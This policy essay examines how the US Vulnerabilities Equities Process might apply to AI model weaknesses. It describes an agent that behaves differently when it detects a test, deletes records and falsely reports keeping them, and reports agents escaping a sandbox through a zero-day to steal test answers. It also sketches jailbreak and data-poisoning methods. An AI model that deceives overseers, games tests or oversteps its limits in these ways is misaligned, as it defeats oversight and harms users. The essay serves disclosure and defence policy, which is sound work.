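Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 fell outside the charter because Anthropic already knew about it. The five invented examples below illustrate different problems that other AI safety findings would raise. The government wrote the charter in 2017 and appears not to have published guidance on applying it to AI models, so what follows is an interpretation of its wording.

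- **The hosted jailbreak.** CAISI tests a chatbot that an American company runs on its own servers. A tester finds that the chatbot will help with any hacking request if the user first asks it to mark a fictional student's exam on the subject.
- **The hidden trigger.** An NSA analyst studies an open-weight model that writes computer code. Whenever a request mentions a certain Baltic port, the model leaves a security hole in the code. Someone caused this by slipping doctored examples into its training data.
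- **The dangerous capability.** During the NSA's classified benchmark, an unreleased American model takes over a simulated company network without human help.
- **The deceptive agent.** CAISI finds that an AI agent obeys a rule against deleting records when its task looks like a test. When the task looks like real work, it deletes them and reports that it kept them.
- **The rival's model.** A rival state's army uses a model to find vehicles in drone photographs. The NSA learns that a pattern of stripes on a truck's roof makes the model miss the truck.

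### Whether each finding is a vulnerability

The charter binds both CAISI and the NSA. Either agency would first have to decide whether it had found a vulnerability, meaning a weakness in an information system that someone could exploit.

The hidden trigger fits this definition best. Anyone who knows the name of the port can try to get it into a target's request and later break in through the hole. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against giving most model weaknesses an entry in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software flaws, but accepts that a deliberately planted trigger may deserve one. The trigger is in particular files and works reliably, so an entry could list the copies users should avoid.

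NVIDIA, by contrast, argues that a jailbroken model is behaving as it was trained to, and that the fault lies with the surrounding application for not catching the request. It compares the model to a database that answers a malicious query passed on by a careless website. But CAISI tested the whole chatbot, including its filters, and the chatbot is an information system with an exploitable weakness whether the fault lies in the model or the application. Carnegie Mellon University's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) defines a vulnerability more broadly, as any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy. The exam-marking trick would meet that definition if the company's ban on helping hackers is a security policy.

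The dangerous capability is not a vulnerability, because the model did what its developer built it to do and nobody exploited a weakness in it. If the model entered the simulated network through an unknown flaw in a real mail server, the NSA would have to submit that flaw, but the charter would still not cover the finding that the model can break into networks.

The deceptive agent may not fit the charter because it can do harm without an attacker. The main danger is that it destroys an honest customer's records, although an intruder might also exploit the behaviour by giving the agent a realistic task that leads it to delete evidence of a break-in. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a category that fits better, the "flaw", which it defines as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. Developers would document what each model is for, and an independent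 panel would settle disputes.

Anyone with a pot of paint could exploit the weakness in the army's model. However, if the army's engineers built the model entirely themselves, the charter probably does not cover it, and the United States would have no reason to help repair it anyway. If they adapted an open-weight model that other people use, the charter probably covers the flaw in the original.

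### When the developer already knows

The charter counts a flaw as publicly known if the vendor knows about it, and AI developers often take part in government tests. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI describes finding and fixing attacks with Anthropic and OpenAI. If the chatbot company's engineers were working with CAISI's tester when the exam-marking trick succeeded, the flaw would not qualify for review.

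But if CAISI worked alone and had not yet reported back, the company might have agreed to the test without anyone there knowing about the problem. The company's servers probably kept a copy of the tester's conversation, but it makes more sense to say that a company knows about a flaw once someone there has understood it. If an unread log counted as knowledge, every jailbreak of a hosted model would be publicly known as soon as someone used it, and agencies could keep using the jailbreak without review.

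Unread reports raise the same problem. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Barton-Cooper recalls that in October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak. He included evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36 per cent of 264 AI vendors provided no disclosure channel, and that jailbreaks were among the problems vendors most often declared out of scope.

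CAISI could keep both of its findings away from the board by reporting them quickly, because the charter exempts flaws that security researchers intend to disclose rapidly. Bypassing the board is probably best for the hosted jailbreak, since CAISI might otherwise have to show it to the CIA and Cyber Command before warning the company.

Under the rule about vendors, the NSA has to submit the hidden trigger for review if an outsider planted it, because the model's publisher, the vendor in this case, doesn't know about it. If the publisher planted it, the flaw counts as publicly known because the vendor already knows, and the NSA could exploit it without submitting it. Users are in more danger in the second case, because the publisher doesn't intend to fix the model. The drafters apparently assumed that a vendor who knows about a flaw wants to fix it.

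### Whether a jailbreak is misuse of a feature

The charter also excludes the misuse of available features, and some jailbreaks look much like ordinary use. Katie Moussouris says she is the only outside expert to have read the report behind the Fable 5 order. In Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, she says researchers gave the model code with known flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. When they then asked it to fix the code, it did, and after a few more requests it wrote test scripts. Moussouris argues that this was standard defensive work and that no jailbreak occurred.

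An agency could stretch that argument to cover almost any jailbreak typed into a model's ordinary text box. But the router's overlong password also goes into an ordinary login box, and that flaw clearly qualifies. A better test is whether the input defeats a protection. The exam-marking trick gets around the chatbot's refusal to help hackers, which is a protection, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

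This test is harder to apply to Fable 5. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and believes the reported technique reached only that margin. The researchers therefore got past a protection, but one that was blocking work the company considers routine.

None of the other findings involves misusing a feature. The hidden trigger is not a feature offered to users, painting a roof does not use any function of the army's model, and the deceptive agent deletes records without anyone misusing it.

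The exclusion for products with no security by design could cause more trouble for open-weight models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* warns that people could strip out these models' safety features, so an agency might argue that the models have no real security to defeat. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, point out that the British government does not disclose flaws in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw would not make the software secure. They warn that similar logic could leave users of many AI systems unaware of the risks.

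That would be a poor reason to keep the hidden trigger secret, because a hospital may know that its model's safeguards are weak and still have no reason to expect deliberate sabotage in the code the model writes.

### What a developer can fix

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system. A router's maker can fix some flaws by adding a length check, but Lohn and Hoffman explain that a model's behaviour comes from data, so there is rarely one faulty line to correct.

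In a competition to protect image-recognition models against subtle patterns that cause mistakes, the winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent. The patterns still fooled it more than half the time. Protecting a model against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a model that is better at finding hidden tanks might be more likely to report tanks that aren't there. Cost is another obstacle to fixing models. OpenAI once left a bug in GPT-3 because retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

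These examples are from 2022 or earlier, but a 2026 RAND study, *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues), reaches a similar conclusion. It identifies 31 classes of weakness in generative AI and finds that many are only partly patchable and can persist from one version of a model to the next. Developers therefore have to rely partly on monitoring and on safeguards around the model.

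With a hosted model, the developer can add such safeguards for everyone at once. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 reached every user within three weeks of the order, whereas a quarter of the routers would never get their patch. However, Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Developers disagree with some researchers about how hard these repairs are. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they hear about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, because blocking a reported technique is easier than removing the weakness behind it. For the exam-marking trick, a report would probably lead to a useful fix within weeks, but someone might later find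 a variation that still works.

The hidden trigger is harder to deal with, because a clean version would not change the copies that hospitals and companies had already downloaded. Alhajjar and colleagues conclude that training data is the riskiest overall of the components they examined, because poisoned data can introduce a weakness that spreads to every deployment.

As with DeepSeek's models, telling users would do more good than releasing a corrected version, and here they could also check the code the model had already written for them. Lohn and Hoffman recommend informing users as well as vendors for this reason. But CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon that coordinates vulnerability reports, notes that the charter covers only whether the vendor learns of a flaw. So the board could vote to disclose the trigger but tell only the publisher, who may have put it there.

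Anthropic's draft severity scale lets assessors raise a jailbreak's rating when no fix is likely soon. Under the retention rule, the same fact favors secrecy, because disclosure would prevent less harm. If the board applied the rule mechanically, it could keep the most dangerous weaknesses secret. It would need to consider ways to reduce the harm other than a fix, such as limiting who can use the model.

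The developer of the unreleased model could limit access or train the model to refuse hacking requests, but defenders want to use the same skill to find flaws in their own code. The developer of the deceptive agent could retrain it, but the new version might only get better at recognising CAISI's test, so a clean result on that test would be weak evidence that the behaviour had gone.

### Weaknesses that several models share

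The exam-marking trick might also work on other companies' chatbots. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that whether a jailbreak transfers to another model depends on how strong it is against the first model and how similarly the two models represent text internally. CAISI could test the trick on each major model.

Suppose the trick works on four companies' chatbots, each with the same number of users. If CAISI tells only one company, three quarters of the users remain exposed. Fixing that company's chatbot could increase their risk, because attackers who find the trick no longer works there may try it on the others.

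Confidentiality agreements can prevent a finder from warning other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons forbids researchers to disclose a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has been repaired. The company's newer programme, which covers jailbreaks of Fable 5 related to hacking, explicitly allows researchers to tell other affected vendors. If CAISI had signed terms like those of the weapons programme, it might need a company's permission to warn that company's competitors.

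The charter's wording is also awkward when a flaw affects several vendors. If one company knows about the flaw and three do not, an agency might argue that it is publicly known and use it against customers of those three. Under a safer reading, each company's product has its own flaw, which remains unknown until that company learns of it.

Models can also have the same kind of weakness without being open to the same prompt. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, found pervasive vulnerabilities in all eight open-weight models tested. Their makers included Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as well as Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to ITPro's *Some of the most popular open weight AI models show ‘profound susceptibility’*. An American agency that kept secret a general method for attacking Chinese models might therefore leave American products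 open to it too.

### The chance that someone else finds it

Nobody seems to have measured rediscovery rates for jailbreaks as RAND and the Harvard team did for software flaws. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests the rate varies widely between models, so a single figure for all of them would be misleading. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

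Research by one of the pair Barton-Cooper and Gleave found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. This makes it less useful to ask whether someone else will rediscover a particular jailbreak. If a chatbot has 200 jailbreaks that work equally well, others may be unlikely to find the exam-marking trick, but someone will almost certainly find one just as good. Blocking only that trick would leave the other 199. Disclosure would help much more if the developer could use it to block the whole class.

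Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, citing Semafor, reports that the government suspected a group linked to China had used the same Fable 5 jailbreak before the order. If so, someone else had found the technique within three days of the model's release. But the basis for the suspicion is unclear and Anthropic disputed it, so it is weak evidence of a high rate of rediscovery.

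An agency that uses a jailbreak against a hosted model sends its prompts through the developer's servers. The developer may notice the prompts and work out the technique, much as the target of a cyberattack might capture an exploit like EternalBlue. The more often the agency uses the jailbreak, the sooner the developer will probably block it.

The hidden trigger might be very hard to rediscover, because a tester would have to mention the right port and then notice the security hole. But whoever planted it already knows about it, so a "nobody but us" argument would fail even if no other researcher ever found the trigger.

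### Which agencies would want secrecy

A jailbreak of a hosted model, like the one for Fable 5, is of little use to intelligence agencies because it only makes a chatbot help the person typing. A jailbreak would be more valuable if it let the NSA hide instructions in an email that made a foreign official's AI agent send back the official's inbox. Officials judging a jailbreak's operational value should therefore find out whether it only produces forbidden answers or also gives access to someone else's information.

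The hidden trigger offers access. If a foreign ministry's programmers used the open-weight model, the NSA could try to get the port's name into a document they gave it, then enter through the resulting hole in their new software. The CIA and Cyber Command might want to do the same. Homeland Security would want to warn American hospitals and banks that use the model, because the agency that planted the trigger might already be inside their systems. The board should probably disclose the trigger to users.

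The NSA would benefit from the dangerous capability by using the model, so its main reason to keep the test result from the developer would be to avoid new restrictions. Agencies that defend networks would need the result before the model's release to prepare for the attacks the capability makes possible. Few agencies could use the deceptive agent's behaviour against a target, because they could not easily control what the agent deleted. Pressure to keep that behaviour secret is more likely to come from officials who want to protect an American company's reputation.

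The Defense Department has the clearest reason for secrecy, because exploiting the flaw in the rival's model could protect soldiers from an air strike. If the rival's army built the model and nobody else uses it, secrecy does almost no harm to the American public.

The military value may still be smaller than it looks. Lohn and Hoffman note that a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher could fail if one image from the wrong angle reveals the launcher. Suppose the pattern hides the launcher in 99 of every 100 photographs, and a drone takes 100 photographs on each flight. If the result for each photograph is independent of the others, the probability that the launcher stays hidden for a whole flight is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The real figure could be quite different because consecutive photographs resemble each other, but a pattern that nearly always works on a single photograph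 can still fail in use.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), another RAND study, examined attacks designed to hide objects from American military AI. It found many of them infeasible because they required too much knowledge of the system or an impractical method. The NSA would face similar difficulties against a rival. It might have no copy of the rival army's model to test, and the flaw could disappear without warning if the army retrained the model. Officials should ask for evidence that the stripes work in the field before they accept the flaw as an overriding reason for secrecy.

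### When American products share the flaw

Suppose the army adapted its model from an American open-weight one, and American border agents use drones built on that same model. Smugglers could exploit the same flaw by painting the stripes on their trucks. The Defense Department would want to keep the flaw secret, while Homeland Security would want it fixed.

Telling the original model's developer about the vulnerability would have limited benefits. A new version might remain partly vulnerable, and it would help the border drones only if someone installed it on them. The rival's engineers could also download the new version, and a published explanation would show them exactly what to correct.

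The board could instead warn the border agents privately and have them add heat-sensing cameras, which would detect a truck's engine whatever was on its roof. Lohn and Hoffman mention additional sensors as one way to protect an AI system without repairing the model. The Americans can therefore sometimes protect their own AI system while leaving the rival's vulnerable, which they can't do with most shared software.

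A private warning works well when one American agency is the only other user, but badly when hundreds of companies have built products on the same model. Warning more companies makes a leak more likely, while any company the government leaves out stays exposed. If stripes that offered an uncertain military advantage also made self-driving cars miss lorries ahead of them, the danger to motorists would outweigh that advantage, and the board should disclose the flaw to the developer and the car makers.

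The table summarises these readings.

| Finding | Inside the charter? | Fixable? | Useful for offence? | Who needs to be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted jailbreak | Probably, if the developer does not know, but CAISI can avoid review by reporting quickly | The reported technique, for all users at once, but probably not the underlying weakness | A little, unless it gives access to someone else's information | The developer, and any other company whose model has the same flaw |
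| Hidden trigger | Yes, unless the publisher planted it | Only in new copies | Yes | Users, and the publisher if it is not a suspect |
| Dangerous capability | No | The developer can restrict it, but at a cost to defenders | Yes, for anyone with access to the model | The developer and agencies that defend networks |
| Deceptive agent | Doubtful | Possibly, but a repair is hard to verify | Rarely | The developer and its customers |
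| Flaw in a rival's model | Only if a commercial or open-source product shares it | Partly | Yes, but it may not work reliably | Nobody outside government if only the rival has it, otherwise exposed American users and sometimes the developer |

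## Arguments and proposals for an AI equities process

The VEP charter would probably cover some model weaknesses, but it seems to leave out dangerous capabilities and many harmful tendencies. An AI equities process would send findings of every kind to an interagency board, which would decide whether to tell the developer or let an agency keep the finding for its own use. The case for such a process has four premises:

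1. Government bodies will hold findings that developers lack.
2. Some agency will want to keep some of those findings secret.
3. Without a review, that agency will decide alone.
4. An interagency board would decide better.

The argument needs all four. If one of them fails, a simpler rule might be enough, or the government might not need a rule at all.

### What the government will know that developers don't

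Most publicly known findings about American models come from joint testing. In CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI and Anthropic said government researchers had found vulnerabilities and attack techniques that nobody had discovered before. This shows that developers miss things, but both companies had given the testers access, and the UK AI Security Institute describes the purpose of such work as finding and fixing weaknesses. If all government testing were like this, officials would rarely know about a weakness for long before the developer did, and a board would have almost nothing to decide.

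However, the government plans a lot of AI work that may not involve developers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise the collection and analysis of foreign AI. It also tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source models for their missions and to test the AI they adopt. An analyst who probes a Chinese open-weight model, or a customised copy of an American one, may have no contact with the company that made it.

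The memorandum has the State Department share findings about foreign AI with allies "as appropriate". That provision does not mention American hospitals or businesses that run the same models, so the government will probably have some findings that developers and users lack. These findings are more likely to concern foreign and open-weight models than large American companies' chatbots.

### Why an agency might want secrecy

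There is no public evidence that an American agency has kept a model weakness for its own use, so this premise depends on whether agencies have a motive to do so. They have a strong motive to keep something like the hidden trigger, but a weak one to keep most jailbreaks of hosted models.

NSPM-11 could make secrecy less or more attractive. The White House wants national security staff to have the most advanced commercial models without delay. If the NSA kept a weakness in one of those models secret, American soldiers and analysts would be exposed too, so the Defense Department would have its own reason to want it fixed.

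But the memorandum also calls for contracts or other means to stop companies from materially modifying, without the government's approval, an AI system that the military depends on. Some government copies will therefore differ from the public version. An agency could add a filter to its own copy without changing the commercial product. Customised models could partly restore the advantage the Allies had when their own cipher machine differed from Enigma. Agencies could then more easily keep a weakness secret while everyone else remained exposed.

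### Who decides now

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. These powers are separate from deciding whether to keep a weakness secret, but they show how much of the new system one agency controls. The order leaves agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

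Other rules may exist in secret. According to Semafor, the White House does not plan to publish the details of its framework for evaluating models, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues. Either the framework or the annex could require other agencies to approve a decision to keep a finding secret. If so, the premise is false, but outsiders cannot tell.

The public rules already give other agencies a say over findings the charter covers, such as a trigger an outsider planted, but apparently not over dangerous capabilities or weaknesses the developer knows about.

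The main risk at CAISI is that officials above it suppress a finding that embarrasses an American company. A duty to report findings to the developer and publish them afterwards would address that risk more directly than a board that weighs intelligence against defence, which would be a poor remedy.

### Whether a board would decide better

An agency that decides alone whether to keep a secret gets most of the benefit but suffers only part of the harm. The retention rule for software flaws compares a flaw's value, *V*, with the expected harm that a repair would prevent, *P* × *H* × *S*. For AI findings, the expected harm should also include any harm that a warning to users would prevent.

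Let *a* be the fraction of the harm that would fall on the agency itself. An agency that considered only its own losses would keep the finding whenever

*V* > *a* × *P* × *H* × *S*

Suppose keeping a hidden trigger secret would cause an expected $50 million of avoidable harm over a year, mostly to hospitals and banks, with a tenth falling on the NSA. The trigger provides intelligence worth $20 million. The NSA would count only its own $5 million loss and keep the trigger secret, whereas a board that counted everyone's losses would disclose it.

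This is the best argument for a board, but it depends on assumptions about how officials behave. Many people at the NSA work on defence and may care about hospitals' losses as much as the agency's own. A board could also make the same mistake if its members deferred to the NSA, or if nobody present could estimate what hospitals stood to lose.

The VEP's published record is too thin to show which is more common. Opponents can fairly ask why anyone should copy a procedure whose results outsiders cannot check. The usual reply is that a new process could publish more from the start. This addresses the secrecy but doesn't show that boards make better decisions. The ten flaws reconsidered in 2023 are not much evidence of that either, since the agencies holding them might have disclosed them anyway.

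Another objection is that a board would give official standing to keeping findings secret. CAISI reports what it finds to developers that cooperate with it, and there is no known procedure for the CIA or Cyber Command to ask it to wait. If CAISI had to submit every jailbreak to a board, each submission would give them a chance to ask, and a vote for secrecy would carry the authority of ten agencies. Supporters can answer that the NSA may already be able to keep many findings secret without asking anyone, and that a vote at least creates a record and a review date. The two should probably follow different rules, since the objection is convincing for CAISI and the reply is convincing for the NSA.

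The case for a new board also depends on how often it would change the outcome. As an invented example, suppose government testers find 100 serious weaknesses in a year, and developers already know about 90 because they took part in the testing. Agencies want to keep three of the other ten secret, and a board overrules them on one. That one decision could protect thousands of hospitals, but with so few cases, it would make more sense to give them to the existing Equities Review Board than to create a second board.

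### Reporting every weakness to the developer

The main alternative to a board is to require government testing bodies to report every model weakness to the developer, with no option to withhold it. CISA already follows a similar policy for the software flaws that people report to it. The rule would largely put into writing what CAISI already does with American companies.

The rule's main benefit is that it helps developers trust testers. Developers give testers access voluntarily and can withhold it, as Anthropic reportedly did with UK AISI over Mythos 5.1. NSPM-11 directs the NSA and other agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A company has more reason to join if it knows the agency must hand over whatever it finds.

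In the example of 100 weaknesses, 90 came from testing with developers. If companies restricted access because agencies might keep findings secret, and testers missed a tenth of those 90 as a result, developers would lose the chance to fix nine weaknesses. In return, agencies could keep three others secret. The intelligence from those three would have to be very valuable to justify the loss.

A reporting rule would also be fast, because nobody would need to vote. Fewer officials would hold details of an unfixed weakness, so those details could be stolen from fewer places.

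In return, the government would give up intelligence, especially from findings like the hidden trigger. Without exceptions, the rule would require the US government to warn even a publisher that had planted a trigger, and to help repair a rival army's model. An intelligence agency could also avoid the rule by giving the work to an office that did not count as a testing body.

A better version would depend on how the government obtained the finding. If it came from access a developer provided or from a researcher's report, the government would always tell the developer. If an agency found the weakness through its own intelligence work, the Equities Review Board would decide whether to tell the developer. The early-access framework under Executive Order 14409 can include conditions on "use", so it could contain the promise to tell developers. Someone would have to check how each finding was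 obtained, because an analyst who had seen a jailbreak during joint testing could later claim to have found it independently. A dated log of findings would help settle disputes.

Developers need enough detail to act on a report. Lohn and Hoffman conclude that people who disclose machine-learning vulnerabilities should try harder to provide exploits. With a working example, the developer can see the failure and then look for variations that get past the fix.

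Deciding when to tell the public is harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) argues that a period of secrecy is useful mainly because it encourages vendors to produce effective patches, so the case for it weakens when a patch is impossible. The discussions it summarises produced no consensus on whether to change the normal practice. A few weeks of secrecy still seem sensible for a hosted chatbot, since the developer can use them to add a safeguard for everyone, but users of an open-weight model may need the warning immediately.

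### Proposals for capabilities and unexpected behaviour

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a system for reporting dangerous capabilities after interviewing 66 experts. A coordinator, ideally inside the US government, would receive evidence from developers, outside evaluators and government testers. It would sort the reports and send the important ones to "defenders", organisations that can reduce the harm. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the defenders might include the health department and companies that make DNA to order.

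In one of their examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. The company tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Agencies then work with the company to find such flaws and get them patched. A year later, a rival state develops a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

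The example is optimistic, given how far behind open-source maintainers had fallen by late 2026, but it shows why early warning helps. Defenders can prepare until hostile groups learn of the capability and steal or train a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want only a small group to know about the capability at first.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* suits harmful tendencies better because its definition of a flaw does not require an attacker. Developers would describe each model's purpose and limits in an extended model card, which could expand to cover common uses they had not foreseen. Automated checks would help confirm reports.

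The proposal also accounts for the mistakes people expect AI models to make. One unwanted email getting past a spam filter is not very informative, but an easy method for getting emails past it is worth reporting. Some failures are unacceptable even once, and others matter only if they happen often.

A government board would have the same difficulty. Suppose an agent deletes records in 3 per cent of realistic tasks. An official who ran 20 such tasks would have a 54 per cent chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing no deletions. The process would need to specify how many trials officials must run before dismissing a report or accepting that a repair has worked.

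### Proposals for jailbreaks

Under the standing process that CNAS proposed, CAISI and the NSA would take in new reports, reproduce each attack along with variations, and test it on other companies' models. They would then assess its severity, inform other agencies and authorise public disclosure. The assessment has four measures:

- **Universality:** whether the jailbreak works on one prompt, on many prompts in one subject, or across several subjects.
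- **Depth:** whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting information or behaviour is, and whether people could already get it elsewhere.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

More severe findings would bring a stronger and faster response. The developer might block the jailbreak, fix its safeguards more broadly, allow access only to users who prove their identity, or withdraw the model from the public. The government could also better protect the computer systems that attackers are likely to target.

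These measures would have helped in the Fable 5 dispute, where Anthropic and the administration disagreed mostly about what the jailbreak unlocked. But CNAS doesn't weight them, so officials could agree on all four and still disagree about withdrawing a model. CNAS also leaves out how soon the developer could fix the jailbreak, which affects whether a short suspension would be enough.

CNAS also proposes monthly meetings with developers to track whether attackers or defenders have the advantage, which can change quickly. In January 2026, testers found no universal jailbreak against Anthropic's new defences in more than 1,700 hours of testing. The next month, UK AISI developed a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. An attacker randomly distorts forbidden prompts so that some get past the safeguards, and uses the share that succeed as a score. The attacker then improves a piece of added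 text while gradually removing the distortions, until the text works on undistorted forbidden prompts.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026 that an independent organisation should handle jailbreaks. It would grade reports by a common standard, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. Everyone would keep the jailbreak private for a limited period while developers fixed it. Afterwards, the researcher could publish the work and receive a reward funded by the developers. The organisation would publish how common and severe jailbreaks were for each model and how long fixes took.

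Parts of this system already exist. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI vulnerabilities to CERT/CC for coordination. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share information. Another proposal, by more than 30 researchers, would give outsiders permission to probe models and a way to disclose flaws publicly. The proposal's lead author, Shayne Longpre, complained that people sometimes report a jailbreak to only one company even though it might affect many, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

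### Which proposals weigh offensive use

All four main proposals organise disclosure and defence, but none has a step for weighing the value of exploiting a finding against the harm of leaving it unfixed. No published proposal appears to name the VEP as its model for AI findings. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, uses similar language in calling for a public debate that "balances the equities of appropriate stakeholders", but it is discussing who should get early access to powerful models, not what to do about the models' weaknesses.

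The table compares the four proposals with the VEP and the rule of reporting everything to the developer.

| Process | Who receives a finding | Who decides | Default | Vote for agencies with offensive missions | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEP | NSA, as secretariat | Equities Review Board | Tell the vendor | Yes | A count of disclosures, so far for one year |
| Reporting rule | The developer, from the testing body | Nobody, because the rule is fixed | Tell the developer | No | Depends on the rule's terms |
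| CNAS | CAISI and the NSA | CAISI and the NSA assess severity, and the government chooses a response | Match the response to the severity | No formal vote, but the NSA helps run the process | Whatever CAISI and the NSA authorise |
| O’Brien and colleagues | A coordinator, ideally in government | The coordinator chooses which defenders to inform | Tell defenders privately first | No | Information released after defenders have had time to act |
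| *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* | The developer | The developer, with an independent panel for disputes | Tell the developer, then the public | No | Reports of recognised flaws |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | An independent organisation | That organisation | Tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies, then the public | No | Researchers' findings after the private period, and figures for each model |

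An AI equities process could supply offensive agencies with jailbreaks even if they had no vote in it. Under the CNAS plan, the NSA could have a working jailbreak and several variations before the developer had fixed any of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal would stop a government body from publishing a jailbreak too early, but an intelligence agency could still use it privately. The VEP would not prevent this either, because it decides whether to tell the developer about a flaw, and here the developer would already know. Both plans need an explicit rule that government recipients may use a reported jailbreak only for defence.

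### Findings that never reach the government

A government process can handle only findings that reach the government, and developers have limited duties to report what they find. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, illustrate this gap with a July 2026 incident. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents built on two of its models could hack, with the agents confined to an environment without internet access. The agents escaped by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the test answers. The agents' willingness to attack an outside company was an AI safety finding, although the vulnerability they exploited was an ordinary software flaw.

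Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define using the same four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, and one of these requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

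Arnold and Llerena conclude that the July incident arguably did not meet all those conditions. OpenAI described it publicly anyway, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. Even when an incident qualifies, the state laws require little more than its date and a brief summary.

Models that only a company's own staff can use create another gap. The America First Policy Institute argues that these include the most capable models in the world, and that companies should disclose them to the government at any stage of development. Early access under Executive Order 14409 depends on a planned release, so a company that plans no release might use a model internally for months without offering it for testing.

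Developers may also have reasons to avoid learning too much about risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that companies could be deterred from documenting risks by the fear that the records would help prove negligence in a lawsuit. Confidentiality agreements can stop outside researchers from telling the government what they have found. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, so a report to a state agency might never reach CAISI.

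Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous capabilities and security failures before anyone is harmed. Companies could include less urgent findings in periodic reports. O'Brien and colleagues warn that vague definitions could lead worried companies to report too much and overwhelm the people who read the reports, so a wider duty to report would need clear thresholds.

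A wider duty to report would also make limits on government use of the reports more important, because companies would have to give unfixed jailbreaks to a government that includes intelligence agencies. China's rule on reporting software flaws raises the same worry. Any law that expands reporting should bar agencies from exploiting what companies report.

### What to copy from the VEP and what to change

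The simplest design would leave CAISI outside the board, require it to report weaknesses to developers, and amend the VEP charter to cover AI findings that agencies make through intelligence work. A designer should keep several parts of the charter:

- The agency that wants secrecy should still have to justify it, because it knows most about the value of the finding and has the strongest reason to exaggerate.
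- Every finding should go to a fixed contact point that keeps a record, so that a small research group gets the same hearing as the head of Amazon.
- Agencies that defend networks should keep their seats, since they can speak for some of the hospitals and businesses that secrecy would expose.
- An agency that discloses a weakness should still have to follow up with the developer. This is even more important for a jailbreak than for most software flaws, because a slightly different prompt may defeat the repair.
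- Testers and security researchers should still be able to bypass the board when they intend to disclose quickly, because a review would only delay the repair.

An amended charter should broaden the definition of a vulnerability to include dangerous capabilities and harmful tendencies as well as weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. Otherwise, agencies would spend their time arguing about whether an AI agent's deceptive behavior counts as a vulnerability.

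The exemption for weaknesses the vendor already knows about should end once an agency wants to exploit one. Users remain exposed until someone fixes the model, so the agency should need the board's permission.

The board also needs to decide who should hear about a weakness, because other developers or users may be better placed to act than the model's developer. It should therefore consider what a warning to users would achieve before treating the difficulty of repairing a model as a reason for secrecy.

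The secretariat should move out of the NSA, which would submit many of the findings and ask to withhold some of them. CISA is a reasonable choice because it defends civilian networks and already coordinates disclosure. CAISI has more relevant expertise and could test the findings, but its small budget and exposure to political pressure make it less suited to keeping the records.

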